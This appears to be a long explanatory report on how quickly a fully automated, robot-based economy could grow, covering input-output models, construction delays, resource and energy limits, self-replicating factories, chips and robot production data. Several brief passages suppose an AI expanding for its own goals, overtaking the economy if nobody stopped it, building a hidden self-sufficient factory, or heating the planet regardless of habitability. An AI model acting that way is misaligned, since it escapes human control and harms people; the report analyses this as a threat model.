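The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation with 398 sectors of the US economy. It uses the 2017 tables, along with official data on each sector's equipment, how fast that equipment wears out and how many hours plants run. Binder removes the human workers and adds two new sectors, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every sector then buys computing to replace all its workers, and robot bodies to replace those who do physical work. The growth rate g is the one at which every sector can grow together:

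x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each sector. A gives the materials and services each sector uses up, D gives the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment each sector needs per unit of annual output. Nothing is left for people to consume.

In Binder's central case, a robot body costs $30,000. Binder uses Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, replaces about 130 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server earns back its cost in about 17 days.

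If plants run at what US statisticians call emergency capacity, the central growth rate is 0.788 a year, so output doubles in about ten and a half months (ln 2/0.788 years). Emergency capacity means running around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and plants keep their present hours, output still doubles in just over two years. Robots and data centres make up about 2 per cent of the fast-growing economy's output, so an error in their cost matters less than one might expect. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing spans a factor of ten thousand, and the tenfold cost increase does not cover its upper end, which is about a hundred times the central estimate.

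Binder then adds other limits one at a time. The table converts the resulting growth rates into doubling times in months.

| What the calculation includes | Present hours | Emergency capacity | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Also doubled equipment costs in mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Also construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
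| Also consumption by people | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Tables for 18 other industrial countries give broadly similar results, so the finding is not specific to American industry. It assumes that sectors could produce many times as much in the same way as they do now. The tables also treat each sector as one product measured in dollars, which could hide a shortage of a particular item, such as the most advanced chips.

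In an economy growing this fast, construction would make up about 20 per cent of output, up from about 5 per cent today, and machinery would make up 17 per cent, up from 1 per cent.

The calculation so far assumes production methods that suit expensive workers and low interest rates. Binder expects an automated economy to change these methods and then grow considerably faster, doubling every four to eight months. It would need no offices or payroll departments. It could build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because if the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the total stock for most of its life. With robot labour costing about 8 per cent of present wages, it could also return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. For example, Binder imagines a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers replacing a modern mill with five.

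Binder is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers, which alone gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months. The shortest doubling times combine all the changes and rely partly on rough guesses about how much engineers could cut the cost of each kind of machine. They also assume no delays for permits and leave out the rising cost of raw materials.

### Construction delays

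A factory produces nothing while builders are still working on it. Suppose each unit of equipment makes σ units of new equipment a year, but the new equipment comes into use only after a delay of τ years. What comes into use today was made by the smaller stock that existed τ years ago. If the stock K grows at a steady rate g, then K was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ) at that time, so

g = σe^(−gτ)

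The table gives the doubling times for σ = 0.8, close to Binder's central rate, and for equipment ten times as productive.

| Delay | Doubling time if σ = 0.8 | Doubling time if σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

With a two-year delay and σ = 0.8, the economy doubles in less time than it takes to put a new factory into use. This is possible because new projects start all the time, before earlier ones are finished, and each round is larger than the last.

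Delays also reduce the benefit of better technology. Equipment that is ten times as productive cuts the doubling time to a tenth if there is no delay, but only to a little over a third if there is a two-year delay. An AI that invented much better machines would therefore still have to find ways to build and install them quickly.

Builders finished Tesla's Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay is about half the construction time because much of the material arrives late, so a factory that takes two years to build corresponds roughly to the one-year row of the table. Binder suggests that robots working day and night could finish in three to six months. That is plausible for an ordinary factory building, since people have already come close, but less certain for plants that need long testing before production starts.

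### From today's economy to a fast-growing one

The invented economy with too few power stations had to spend a year building more. The United States would have a similar problem on a larger scale, because it makes many consumer goods and services but relatively little machinery and metal. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the shift toward machinery and metal would take if full automation arrived all at once. In its model, a planner chooses how much to invest in each of 71 sectors to make the economy grow as fast as possible while keeping people's consumption at its present level.

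Machinery and metal production double within months because they start from so little. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest to expand of the sectors that growth requires, because they are already large and need a great deal of equipment for each unit of output. With plants running their present hours, utilities take 4.3 years to double, 1.9 years to double again and 1.5 years to double a third time. At emergency capacity, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, or 4.3 years if construction delays average half a year and people consume half of all output.

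A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that has already spent several years reorganizing. Tearing down houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most, because people still use most of these buildings and little of what they contain is useful in a factory.

Robots would multiply faster than power stations. At emergency capacity, their number would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth.

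Binder also considers investors who build a separate, fully automated industry and keep adding to it from the rest of the economy. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 per cent of GDP each year, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1 per cent. With 130 times less investment, the automated industry needs about seven more doublings to reach the same size, and each takes roughly a year. An AI that began with a small share of the economy could therefore overtake the rest within a couple of decades, as long as nobody stopped it and it could keep buying what it needed.

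Human workers would be important in the early years. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction work, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. In a 2025 Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also put the first doubling of robot industry at about a year. They suggest that AIs could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers before robots replaced them. That gain would equal more than three doublings and make up for much of the slow start in Binder's model.

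Differences between factories are a reason for caution about the tenfold figure. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90 per cent of the others produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the difference in productivity between plants comes from management, research, computing and education, the factors that AI could most plausibly improve. Raising every plant to the best current practice would therefore achieve only a small part of a tenfold increase. The rest would have to come from better technology, longer hours or moving large numbers of people into physical work.

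### Minerals, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would use up the richest deposits and leave miners with poorer ones. Copper is probably the metal for which this matters most. The ore that miners work contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of equipment means mining roughly as much again. Binder estimates that miners would then be working ore with 0.37 per cent copper, and that an economy ten times the present size would need ore with about 0.15 per cent. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy.

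Even so, metals barely affect the growth rate over the first few doublings. The economy would need far more iron than copper, and iron ore is plentiful. Manufacturers could also use aluminium instead of copper for most electrical purposes, though the equipment would be somewhat bulkier. Binder calculates that realistic increases in the cost of mining metals would lower the central rate of 0.788 by only about 0.02.

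Oil is a more serious limit. People have already extracted about half of the 3,100 billion barrels that current technology can recover. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock as large as today's would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would take more oil than remains. An economy that doubled every year would therefore run short of oil after about two years. If oil and gas production needed ten times as much equipment as now, the growth rate would fall to 0.41 per year, a doubling time of about 20 months.

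Coal could supply energy for much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Nearly everything could instead run on electricity from nuclear or solar power. At costs projected for 2030, Binder's central estimate of the growth rate falls to 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar power with four hours of battery storage. These rates give doubling times of about 17 and 18 months, before allowing for construction delays or consumption. The solar figure is too favourable because four hours of storage would not get a solar-powered grid through the night, and Binder has agreed that it is not enough.

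Given these calculations, a permanent shortage of raw materials seems unlikely to stop growth in the first few doublings, but a one-year doubling time looks harder to sustain. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would probably take closer to two years to double. Solar panels designed for quick manufacture instead of long life might shorten that time, but nobody yet makes them at scale.

### What people consume and who would buy the rest

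An owner who reinvested everything would never benefit from the machines. Economists often model the choice between consuming now and investing with a formula that gives the best growth rate for people who care about both:

g = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the fastest possible growth rate, ρ is how quickly people discount the future, and η is higher for people who want steadier consumption over time and so are less willing to wait for large gains later. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 a year falls to 0.33, and the doubling time rises from 14 months to about two years. If people thought a catastrophe might soon destroy their savings, they would discount the future more and invest less. A military race would push them to invest more.

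Firms also need customers. While the economy was expanding, many customers would be other firms buying machines, but those firms would invest only if they expected someone to buy the final products. People could use far more goods than they have now. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. But if robots took most of the jobs and a small group of owners received the income, poorer people could not afford the goods they needed unless governments or the owners shared the money.

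Input-output tables cannot settle whether an AI that controls robots would build more of them, because they describe what an economy could produce, not what its owners would choose. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly objected that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

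Weak demand would slow an AI that expands for its own goal less than it would slow a profit-seeking company. The AI would need customers only while it had to buy things from people, and it would have less need to do so if it controlled its own mines, factories and power supply.

### Weak links

Most economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or about 1 per cent in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Binder objects that Acemoglu's method essentially assumes that AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. The doubling-time calculation and Acemoglu's estimate could both be right, because the first assumes AI that can do every job, while Acemoglu estimated the effect of limited AI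 over ten years.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, offer a stronger challenge because they allow AI to keep improving. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Machines can take over a task once they do it more cheaply than people, but a large amount of one task cannot make up for too little of another. In a simple version with two tasks, done in amounts a and b,

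output = 1/(1/a + 1/b)

If a and b are both 1, output is 0.5. If machines take over the first task and do ten times as much of it, while people still do the second, output rises to 0.91. Even if the machines did an infinite amount of the first task, output would reach only 1, because the task that people still do has become a *weak link*.

Jones and Tonetti test the idea on US data. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti conclude that long-run growth came from better machines together with their spread to more tasks. They used an AI research tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research, to measure which tasks businesses had automated.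 They call this measurement "heroic", and the exact percentages may be unreliable.

In the model's projections, growth speeds up slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates without limit, but not until around 2060. In another version of the simulation, growth also eventually accelerates without limit, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

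Binder replies to this kind of argument that people freed from automated tasks can move to the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. The arithmetic is correct under certain conditions. For example, if a hundred people work on 20 tasks, five on each, and machines take over 19 of the tasks, the other 95 people can join the five on the last one. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so total output can rise twentyfold if the machines also increase output on the other 19 tasks twentyfold.

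This assumes that every displaced worker can do the remaining task. The table shows how far output could grow if only some of them can.

| Share of work that AI cannot do | All displaced workers can do it | Half can | One in ten can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 10.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 50.5 times | 10.9 times |

If the last 5 per cent is cleaning or carrying, Binder's figure is about right, and an economy that doubled every year could grow for more than four years before it ran short of people. If that 5 per cent is repairing chip-making machines, which takes years to learn, output might not triple. Location could matter as much as skill, as in Lee's example of a mine in Chile that needs someone on site.

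The 1950 result does not refute Binder's reply, because people then did far more than one task in 20. But it does show how much growth depends on automation reaching that point. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, businesses have historically automated about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, reducing the remaining tasks to a twentieth of their present number would take about 150 years, compared with about 13 years at 20 per cent a year. Binder's calculation begins after this process is complete, and growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do the last tasks. Their main disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will be able to do nearly everything.

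However, growth in physical production does not require full automation of the economy. Jones and Tonetti include services such as childcare and teaching, while Binder counts only the industries that produce machines, materials and energy. A shortage of childcare workers would not slow steel production. An industry that builds robots could therefore start to grow quickly while people still did many other jobs, as long as its own supply chain contained none of the weak links.

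## Engineering studies of industries that can copy themselves

Input-output tables may not show a shortage of a single part, and a factory can stop for lack of a part that costs almost nothing. Engineers have therefore tried to list the machines, parts and materials an automated industry would need, and asked whether the industry could make all of them itself.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

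In the late 1940s, John von Neumann set out to show how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) reviews the arguments that this was impossible. One was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, in the way that an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line. Another was that the machine would need a complete description of itself. Since the description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

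Von Neumann's design has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description. The constructor can build any machine whose description it receives. The copier duplicates descriptions without interpreting them. The description covers the other three parts but not itself.

The controller first passes the description to the constructor, which follows it to build a second constructor, copier and controller. This new machine cannot build anything, including a copy of itself, without a description. The controller therefore has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate in the new machine and switches the machine on. If the first machine only copied its description, it would end up with two descriptions and no second machine. The description does not have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it, as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any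 language.

Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, following it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. In a robot industry, the description would consist of design files and control software. Computers can copy these very easily, but the constructor is difficult to supply.

Von Neumann described a physical version only informally. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether its instructions call for it, and either attaches it or throws it back. His formal proof concerns an abstract version on a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. The proof shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but the grid leaves out practical problems such as mining ore and replacing worn bearings, and the machine in the sea starts with finished parts. NASA's study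 gives an extreme case, a robot that copies itself only in the sense that it inserts a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA designed a Moon factory that would have to make its own parts from soil. A spacecraft would land a "seed" of machines. Some robots would melt soil into paving slabs, and others would dig up soil for a chemical plant, which would extract the elements the factory needed. Other machines would cast the parts, finish them with lasers and assemble them, all under a roof of solar cells. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the main figures.

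| Feature | Design value |
|---|---|
| Mass of the seed | 100 tons |
| Time to set up | 1 year |
| Time to make its own mass | 1 year |
| Power | 1.7 megawatts |
| Diameter at the start | 120 metres |
| Closure | 100% of materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily of information |

The exception for information means that people on Earth could direct the factory, as long as they sent it no parts.

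The team assumed the mass and the replication time instead of deriving them. The assumed mass of a hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, and earlier studies had used similar figures. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the design at a conference, estimated the power requirement at 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts and called their numbers "only crude estimates".

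The 100 per cent closure was also a goal, and the team did not show that the factory would reach it. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts. To make them all in a year, a casting robot would have to prepare moulds for about one part every 30 seconds. A rigorous proof would have to list every part and show that the factory could make enough of each in time, which the appendix says would probably take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system. It argues instead that most machines consist of common parts such as bolts, springs and pipes, and that four basic processes could make most of these.

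If such a factory worked, it would make very large projects possible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an earlier calculation in which a 100-ton lunar plant that did not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the plant could double every year, then by the same reasoning as for the thousand robots, it should spend twelve years copying itself and then make the solar cells in a year and a half.

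If a factory can make its own mass in a year, the number of factories may double in less than a year. If each factory works alone on its own copy, the new machines do nothing until the copy is finished, and one factory becomes 1,024 after ten years. If all the factories work together on one copy at a time, each copy starts work sooner. Freitas and Zachary's formula gives more than 12,000 factories after ten years in this case, a doubling time of about eight months. This would require factories to share work without delay, which gets harder as they spread out.

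A later plan for lunar industry would start without full closure. Early machines would be crude and depend on imports, and each generation would make more of the next. Rockets would land about 12 tons of equipment over some 20 years, and people on Earth would operate it remotely at first. The industry would end up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. If rockets delivered 41 tons instead, to support faster manufacturing, it could reach 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. In this model, importing about three and a half times as much equipment makes the final industry about 250 times as large.

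Nobody has built either of these industries. On Earth, the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced in 1980 that it would open a factory where robots made other robots, but Freitas and Zachary report that the company still expected to need 100 supervisory staff. For the Moon, *Are self replicating machines feasible* describes a 72-kilogram package intended to extract water ice and make oxygen from lunar soil. This would be a useful first step in supplying a factory, but making a motor would require far more.

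### Closure and the parts a factory cannot make

The closure of a self-replicating industry is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can supply. Freitas and Zachary ask separately whether the industry can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. The industry must also be able to make the tools that make the parts.

When a factory adds a machine to make a part it couldn't make before, the machine has parts of its own, and the factory may be unable to make some of those. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of parts, and making them requires, on average, one new kind for every two. The first round adds 500 kinds, the next adds 250, and the total approaches 2,000. If every ten kinds require nine new ones, the total approaches 10,000. If each kind requires one or more new kinds, the total grows without limit. Engineers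 can reduce the number of new kinds by using the same few parts in many machines.

The world's industry, with people's help, already makes all the machines it uses, so a complete set must exist. No one knows how small such a set can be. NASA's 100-ton seed is a guess. If the minimum is millions of tons, an AI could not build a self-sufficient industry in one hidden factory.

Using fewer materials helps too. Freitas and Zachary calculated, for three different lists of materials, how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every element in a kilogram of its own machinery.

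| List of materials | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| US consumption in 1968, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industry, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, the factory could obtain more than 90 per cent of what it needed from only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Nearly all the effort goes into the last few rare elements, so Freitas and Zachary suggest that importing 5 to 10 per cent of the mass may be cheaper. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts". Typical examples are chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. On Earth, an industry could mine concentrated ores instead of ordinary soil, so the figures would be less extreme.

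The RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing in 2005, is a real machine that partly copies itself. It prints many of the plastic parts for another RepRap, but people have to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printer. Closure is therefore far from complete, and the number of RepRaps depends on how many people want to build one.

Imports can limit a self-copying factory's growth even when they are a small share of its mass. Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 95 per cent of a copy of itself in a year but must import the other 5 tons as chips and bearings. Ten years of doubling would need more than 5,000 tons of imports. If suppliers can deliver only 50 tons a year, and the factories do not stockpile, the number of factories doubles for four years. After that, it rises by only ten a year, however quickly the factories can make everything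 else.

| Share of its own mass each factory makes | Imports per copy | Factories after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 43 |
| 95% | 5 tons | 76 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 264 |
| 100% | None | 1,024 |

Raising closure from 95 to 99 per cent cuts imports by four-fifths but delays the shortage by only a little over two doublings. If the supply of imports grew by 20 per cent a year, the number of factories would eventually grow at that rate too. An industry with less than full closure can therefore keep doubling quickly only if its suppliers also expand quickly or it replaces them.

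### Advanced chips

Chips are probably the hardest of these imports to replace. NASA's team roughly estimated that a plant making chips for the electronics of 1980 would weigh 7 tons and draw about 20 kilowatts. The most advanced chips today require extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print tiny patterns on silicon. One lithography machine of this kind weighs more than NASA's entire seed, and the Dutch company ASML has been the only supplier.

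Binder's calculation for the US economy started a dispute about whether chips would limit growth. One reader thought the most advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck. The reader said that doubling their production every year with current technology could be difficult, though probably not enough to prevent fast growth overall, and that the limit might appear only after several doublings. Binder answered that chip production accounts for a small share of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about its cost, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by building more factories at once.

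Suppose chip production has to double every year and a new chip factory takes three years to come into use. In three years the industry will need eight times its present capacity, so it must already be building seven times as much as it has. This is affordable if chip factories are 1 per cent of all equipment, but if they are 10 per cent, the unfinished factories would cost up to 70 per cent as much as all the equipment now in use.

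The method, even when affordable, works only if someone started those factories in time. Factories begun today would produce nothing for three years, while robots that doubled every year would become eight times as numerous. Binder's answer is therefore stronger for an economy that is already growing fast than for one just starting to grow. Binder modeled the transition and saw no sign of a chip shortage, but acknowledged not having investigated chips in detail. In later estimates, Binder gives chip factories extra time for commissioning. These estimates also include the gradual rise in the share of usable chips among the delays that even robots working nonstop could not eliminate.

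The number of chips needed also depends on how much computing it takes to control a robot. Binder's central assumption is that a server with eight AI chips could run about 30 robots around the clock, or nearly four per chip. At the upper end of the range Binder cites, each robot would need about 27 chips. These would cost some $1.4 million with their share of the data centre, compared with $30,000 for the robot's body, so chips would be most of the cost of expansion. Binder accepts that growth could slow seriously if AI were much less efficient, but expects the computing needed for a given task to keep falling.

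Another reader argued that extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips, might be hard to expand, but that older kinds of chips would be much easier to make in large numbers. Motors and sensors can use older chips. An AI might also use them to control robots, though it would need more electricity and larger data centres.

An AI that starts with few robots could manage without a chip factory for a long time. Chips are light and easy to store, and Jason Li's estimate for Epoch AI implies that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run at least 33 million agents. If each agent could direct one robot, a thousand robots could double 15 times before exceeding that number. Fewer agents would be available in practice because people use those chips for other work, and controlling a robot may take more or less computing than running a language model. But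 the estimate suggests that the first doublings of a small robot industry depend on access to existing chips. Chip production would limit growth later, or as soon as those chips wore out and nobody supplied more.

### Comparisons with flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that the first doubling of a robot industry would take about a year with present technology. In their Forethought note, they use biology to estimate how fast later doublings could become. Some bacteria double in hours, but bacteria are very simple, so the note looks at animals with brains, which can act on what they sense. Fruit fly populations can double in days in the best conditions, and rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that doubling in days or weeks would be a reasonable upper limit on the speed of robot doublings.

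They also suggest how an industry might get there. Making more of a product usually makes it cheaper, and from the records of other industries, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the number of robots takes a year to double at first, three doublings of the growth rate would cut that time to about six and a half weeks.

| Doublings of the robot stock for each doubling of the growth rate | Growth in the robot stock by then | Time taken |
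|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 1.75 years |
| 3 | 512 times | 5.25 years |
| 5 | 32,768 times | 8.75 years |

The table assumes that costs keep falling at the same pace and that resources do not run short. In past industries, costs fell over many years of research, and it is uncertain whether AI could fit the same progress into weeks. The supply of any chips or bearings bought from outside would also have to grow at the same speed.

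Animals show that physics allows complicated things to reproduce quickly. They are weaker evidence about factories, partly because animals start with ingredients that other organisms have made. A rat rearranges sugars, fats and proteins from its food into another rat, much as von Neumann's machine assembles a copy of itself from a sea of parts. A factory that starts with ore has to make its ingredients too. Animals are also made of materials that form in water at body temperature, while steel, glass and silicon require furnaces. Finally, rats only make more rats, but a useful industry must also make things unlike itself, such as power lines and chip factories. Davidson and Hadshar recognise this last problem and suggest that the machines could reproduce first, then build more complex things with instructions from AIs.

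The fastest-growing algae and cyanobacteria need little more than sunlight, air, water and minerals, and they double every couple of hours. But, as Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, they cannot generate electricity or carry energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an industrial economy.

### Smaller machines

Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones, and there is a mechanical reason to expect the same of machines. If a machine tool were a fifth as large in every dimension but its blade moved at the same speed, its cut would be a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so it would process 1/25 as much metal per hour. But it would have only 1/125 of the mass, so it would process its own mass in metal five times as fast.

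An engineer who responded to Binder's estimates used this reasoning to design a miniature machine shop. The full-sized version, with human workers, would double in about a year. Running it around the clock, using less durable equipment and making everything five times smaller would cut the doubling time to about five weeks, with the smaller size contributing the most. Miniature machines could multiply first and then build full-sized ones.

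The engineer lists ovens and electric motors among the machines that do not shrink so well. Small ovens lose heat faster for their size, and smaller parts need finer tolerances. Chips are no easier to make in a smaller factory, because their patterns are already close to the smallest anyone can print. Freitas and Zachary found that many systems in the lunar design were already near the size below which they would need a complete redesign. The smallest practical version of one chemical plant weighed about a ton. A five-week doubling time is therefore more plausible for simple metal parts than for everything a robot needs.

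### How fast solar power could reproduce

Binder uses physics instead of biology to estimate the maximum speed, by calculating how soon a power system could generate the energy needed to build another. Ordinary solar panels take about a year, largely because manufacturers design them to last decades outdoors. In a fast-growing economy, panels, like other machines, could be cheaper and wear out sooner.

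Binder's design is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and should last a year. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night, and aluminium cables carry power 1,000 kilometres. Building the whole system takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt of average power it delivers. Since one watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, the system repays this energy in

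0.9 / 0.0864 ≈ 10.4 days

The energy used to build the factories and the time needed to process materials raise the shortest possible doubling time to about 16 days. For other versions of the design, it ranges from 9 to 23 days. With factories as heavy as today's, the 1,000-kilometre system would take about 32 days, not counting delays.

These figures are a limit for one part of the economy, and they depend on technology that does not yet work at scale. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Binder also used an AI model, Claude, to estimate the mass and construction time of many of the factories. Still, the conclusion that solar power could double in weeks allows for considerable error, because even doubling the estimate for today's heavy factories would give a doubling time of only about two months.

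Even if solar power could double quickly, the rest of the economy would take longer. Binder calculates that an economy using existing methods, but without equipment for human workers, would double in about seven months. If energy were free, this would fall only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel mills would still take time to reproduce. Binder thinks robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does, but finds them much harder to analyse from basic physics.

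### Sunlight and waste heat

Energy supply would eventually limit growth on Earth. A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and Binder's panels would deliver about 40 of those watts. If they covered all the world's land, they would supply around 6,000 terawatts. That is about 330 times today's power use of about 18 terawatts, or a little over eight doublings.

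Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher limit for solar power on Earth, about 3,000 times today's energy use. The two figures differ by a factor of nine, or only about three doublings. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach either limit within 12 years. Solar power elsewhere in the solar system could supply a billion times as much, enough for 30 more doublings, but only if industry could build in space.

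These limits would hardly affect an AI with a thousand robots. A humanoid robot uses roughly one kilowatt, so a billion would use about one terawatt. Building them and running their factories and data centres would take more power, but the robots could still double in number many times before sunlight ran short. However, solar panels would compete with farms, forests and cities for land long before they covered all of it.

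Nuclear power would need much less land, but almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that growth in computing could upset the climate because the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The heat from present energy use has a tiny effect. The Earth radiates about 122,000 terawatts, and a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 1 per cent more heat would warm the planet by about 0.6°C. The table applies this rule to power from sources such as nuclear fusion. It leaves out greenhouse gases and effects such as extra water vapour, which would add to the warming.

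| Doublings of today's power use | Power in terawatts | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.01°C |
| 3 | 144 | 0.1°C |
| 6 | 1,150 | 0.6°C |
| 8 | 4,600 | 2.4°C |
| 10 | 18,400 | 9°C |

Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight. They still warm places where they cover pale surfaces, such as desert sand, that would have reflected more of the light. More efficient chips could do more computing for the same heat. People would have strong reasons to stop well before ten doublings. An AI that did not need a habitable planet might continue, though its machines would become harder to cool as the air warmed.

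## Production records and wartime precedents

Sunlight and waste heat would limit a growing robot industry only after many doublings. The first few doublings depend on factors such as how soon a new factory can open and whether suppliers make enough gears. Production records show how fast people have expanded other industries when they had to.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses such records to estimate how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It starts with present trends and past surges in demand, including those of the Second World War, then checks the results against factory construction times and the supply of parts. It assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion.

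### Robots made today

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |

Humanoid numbers appear to be growing fastest, and extending their trend to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider the trend a poor guide, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Humanoids can also do little useful work yet, so most buyers want them for research or publicity and are unlikely to need millions.

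Sales of UBTech's full-size humanoids are an extreme case of growth. The company sold 921 in the first half of 2026, up 1,947 per cent from a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That implies it sold 45 in the first half of 2025 and that sales doubled in less than three months on average. At that pace, UBTech would sell nearly 390,000 in the first half of 2028.

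Even the current number of humanoids depends on what counts as one. Fortune (2026) put worldwide shipments in 2025 at more than 13,000, with the Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree shipping over 5,000 each. UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids of all sizes in the first half of 2026, and its reported growth implies sales of nearly 4,400 in the first half of 2025. Fortune's total seems to leave fewer than that for all manufacturers besides AGIBOT and Unitree in the whole of 2025, so the two counts probably treat small humanoids differently.

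Quadrupeds are a better guide because customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers sell them for over 90 per cent less than the American company Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest cost about $1,600.

Factories have used robotic arms for decades, and their number grows much more slowly. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a press release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11 per cent. The number in use rose by only about 400,000, to 5 million, so roughly three in ten of the new robots replaced old ones. The stock grew by 9 per cent, and at that rate it would double in eight years. The IFR expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would mean slower annual growth in installations than in 2025.

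China's official figures suggest a faster pace. China's statistics bureau counted 635,056 industrial robots made in the first seven months of 2026, up 28.5 per cent, according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese news report *Trung Quốc biến robot trở thành công nhân*. At that rate, output would double in under three years. But the IFR expects factories worldwide to install only 655,000 in all of 2026, so the bureau almost certainly counts machines that the IFR leaves out.

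### Company targets and actual output

Companies often announce how many robots a factory is designed to make, which can be far more than it produces. The table compares targets with reported output or sales.

| Company | Target or planned capacity | Reported output or sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 1 million a year at Fremont, California | No figure published by October 2026 |
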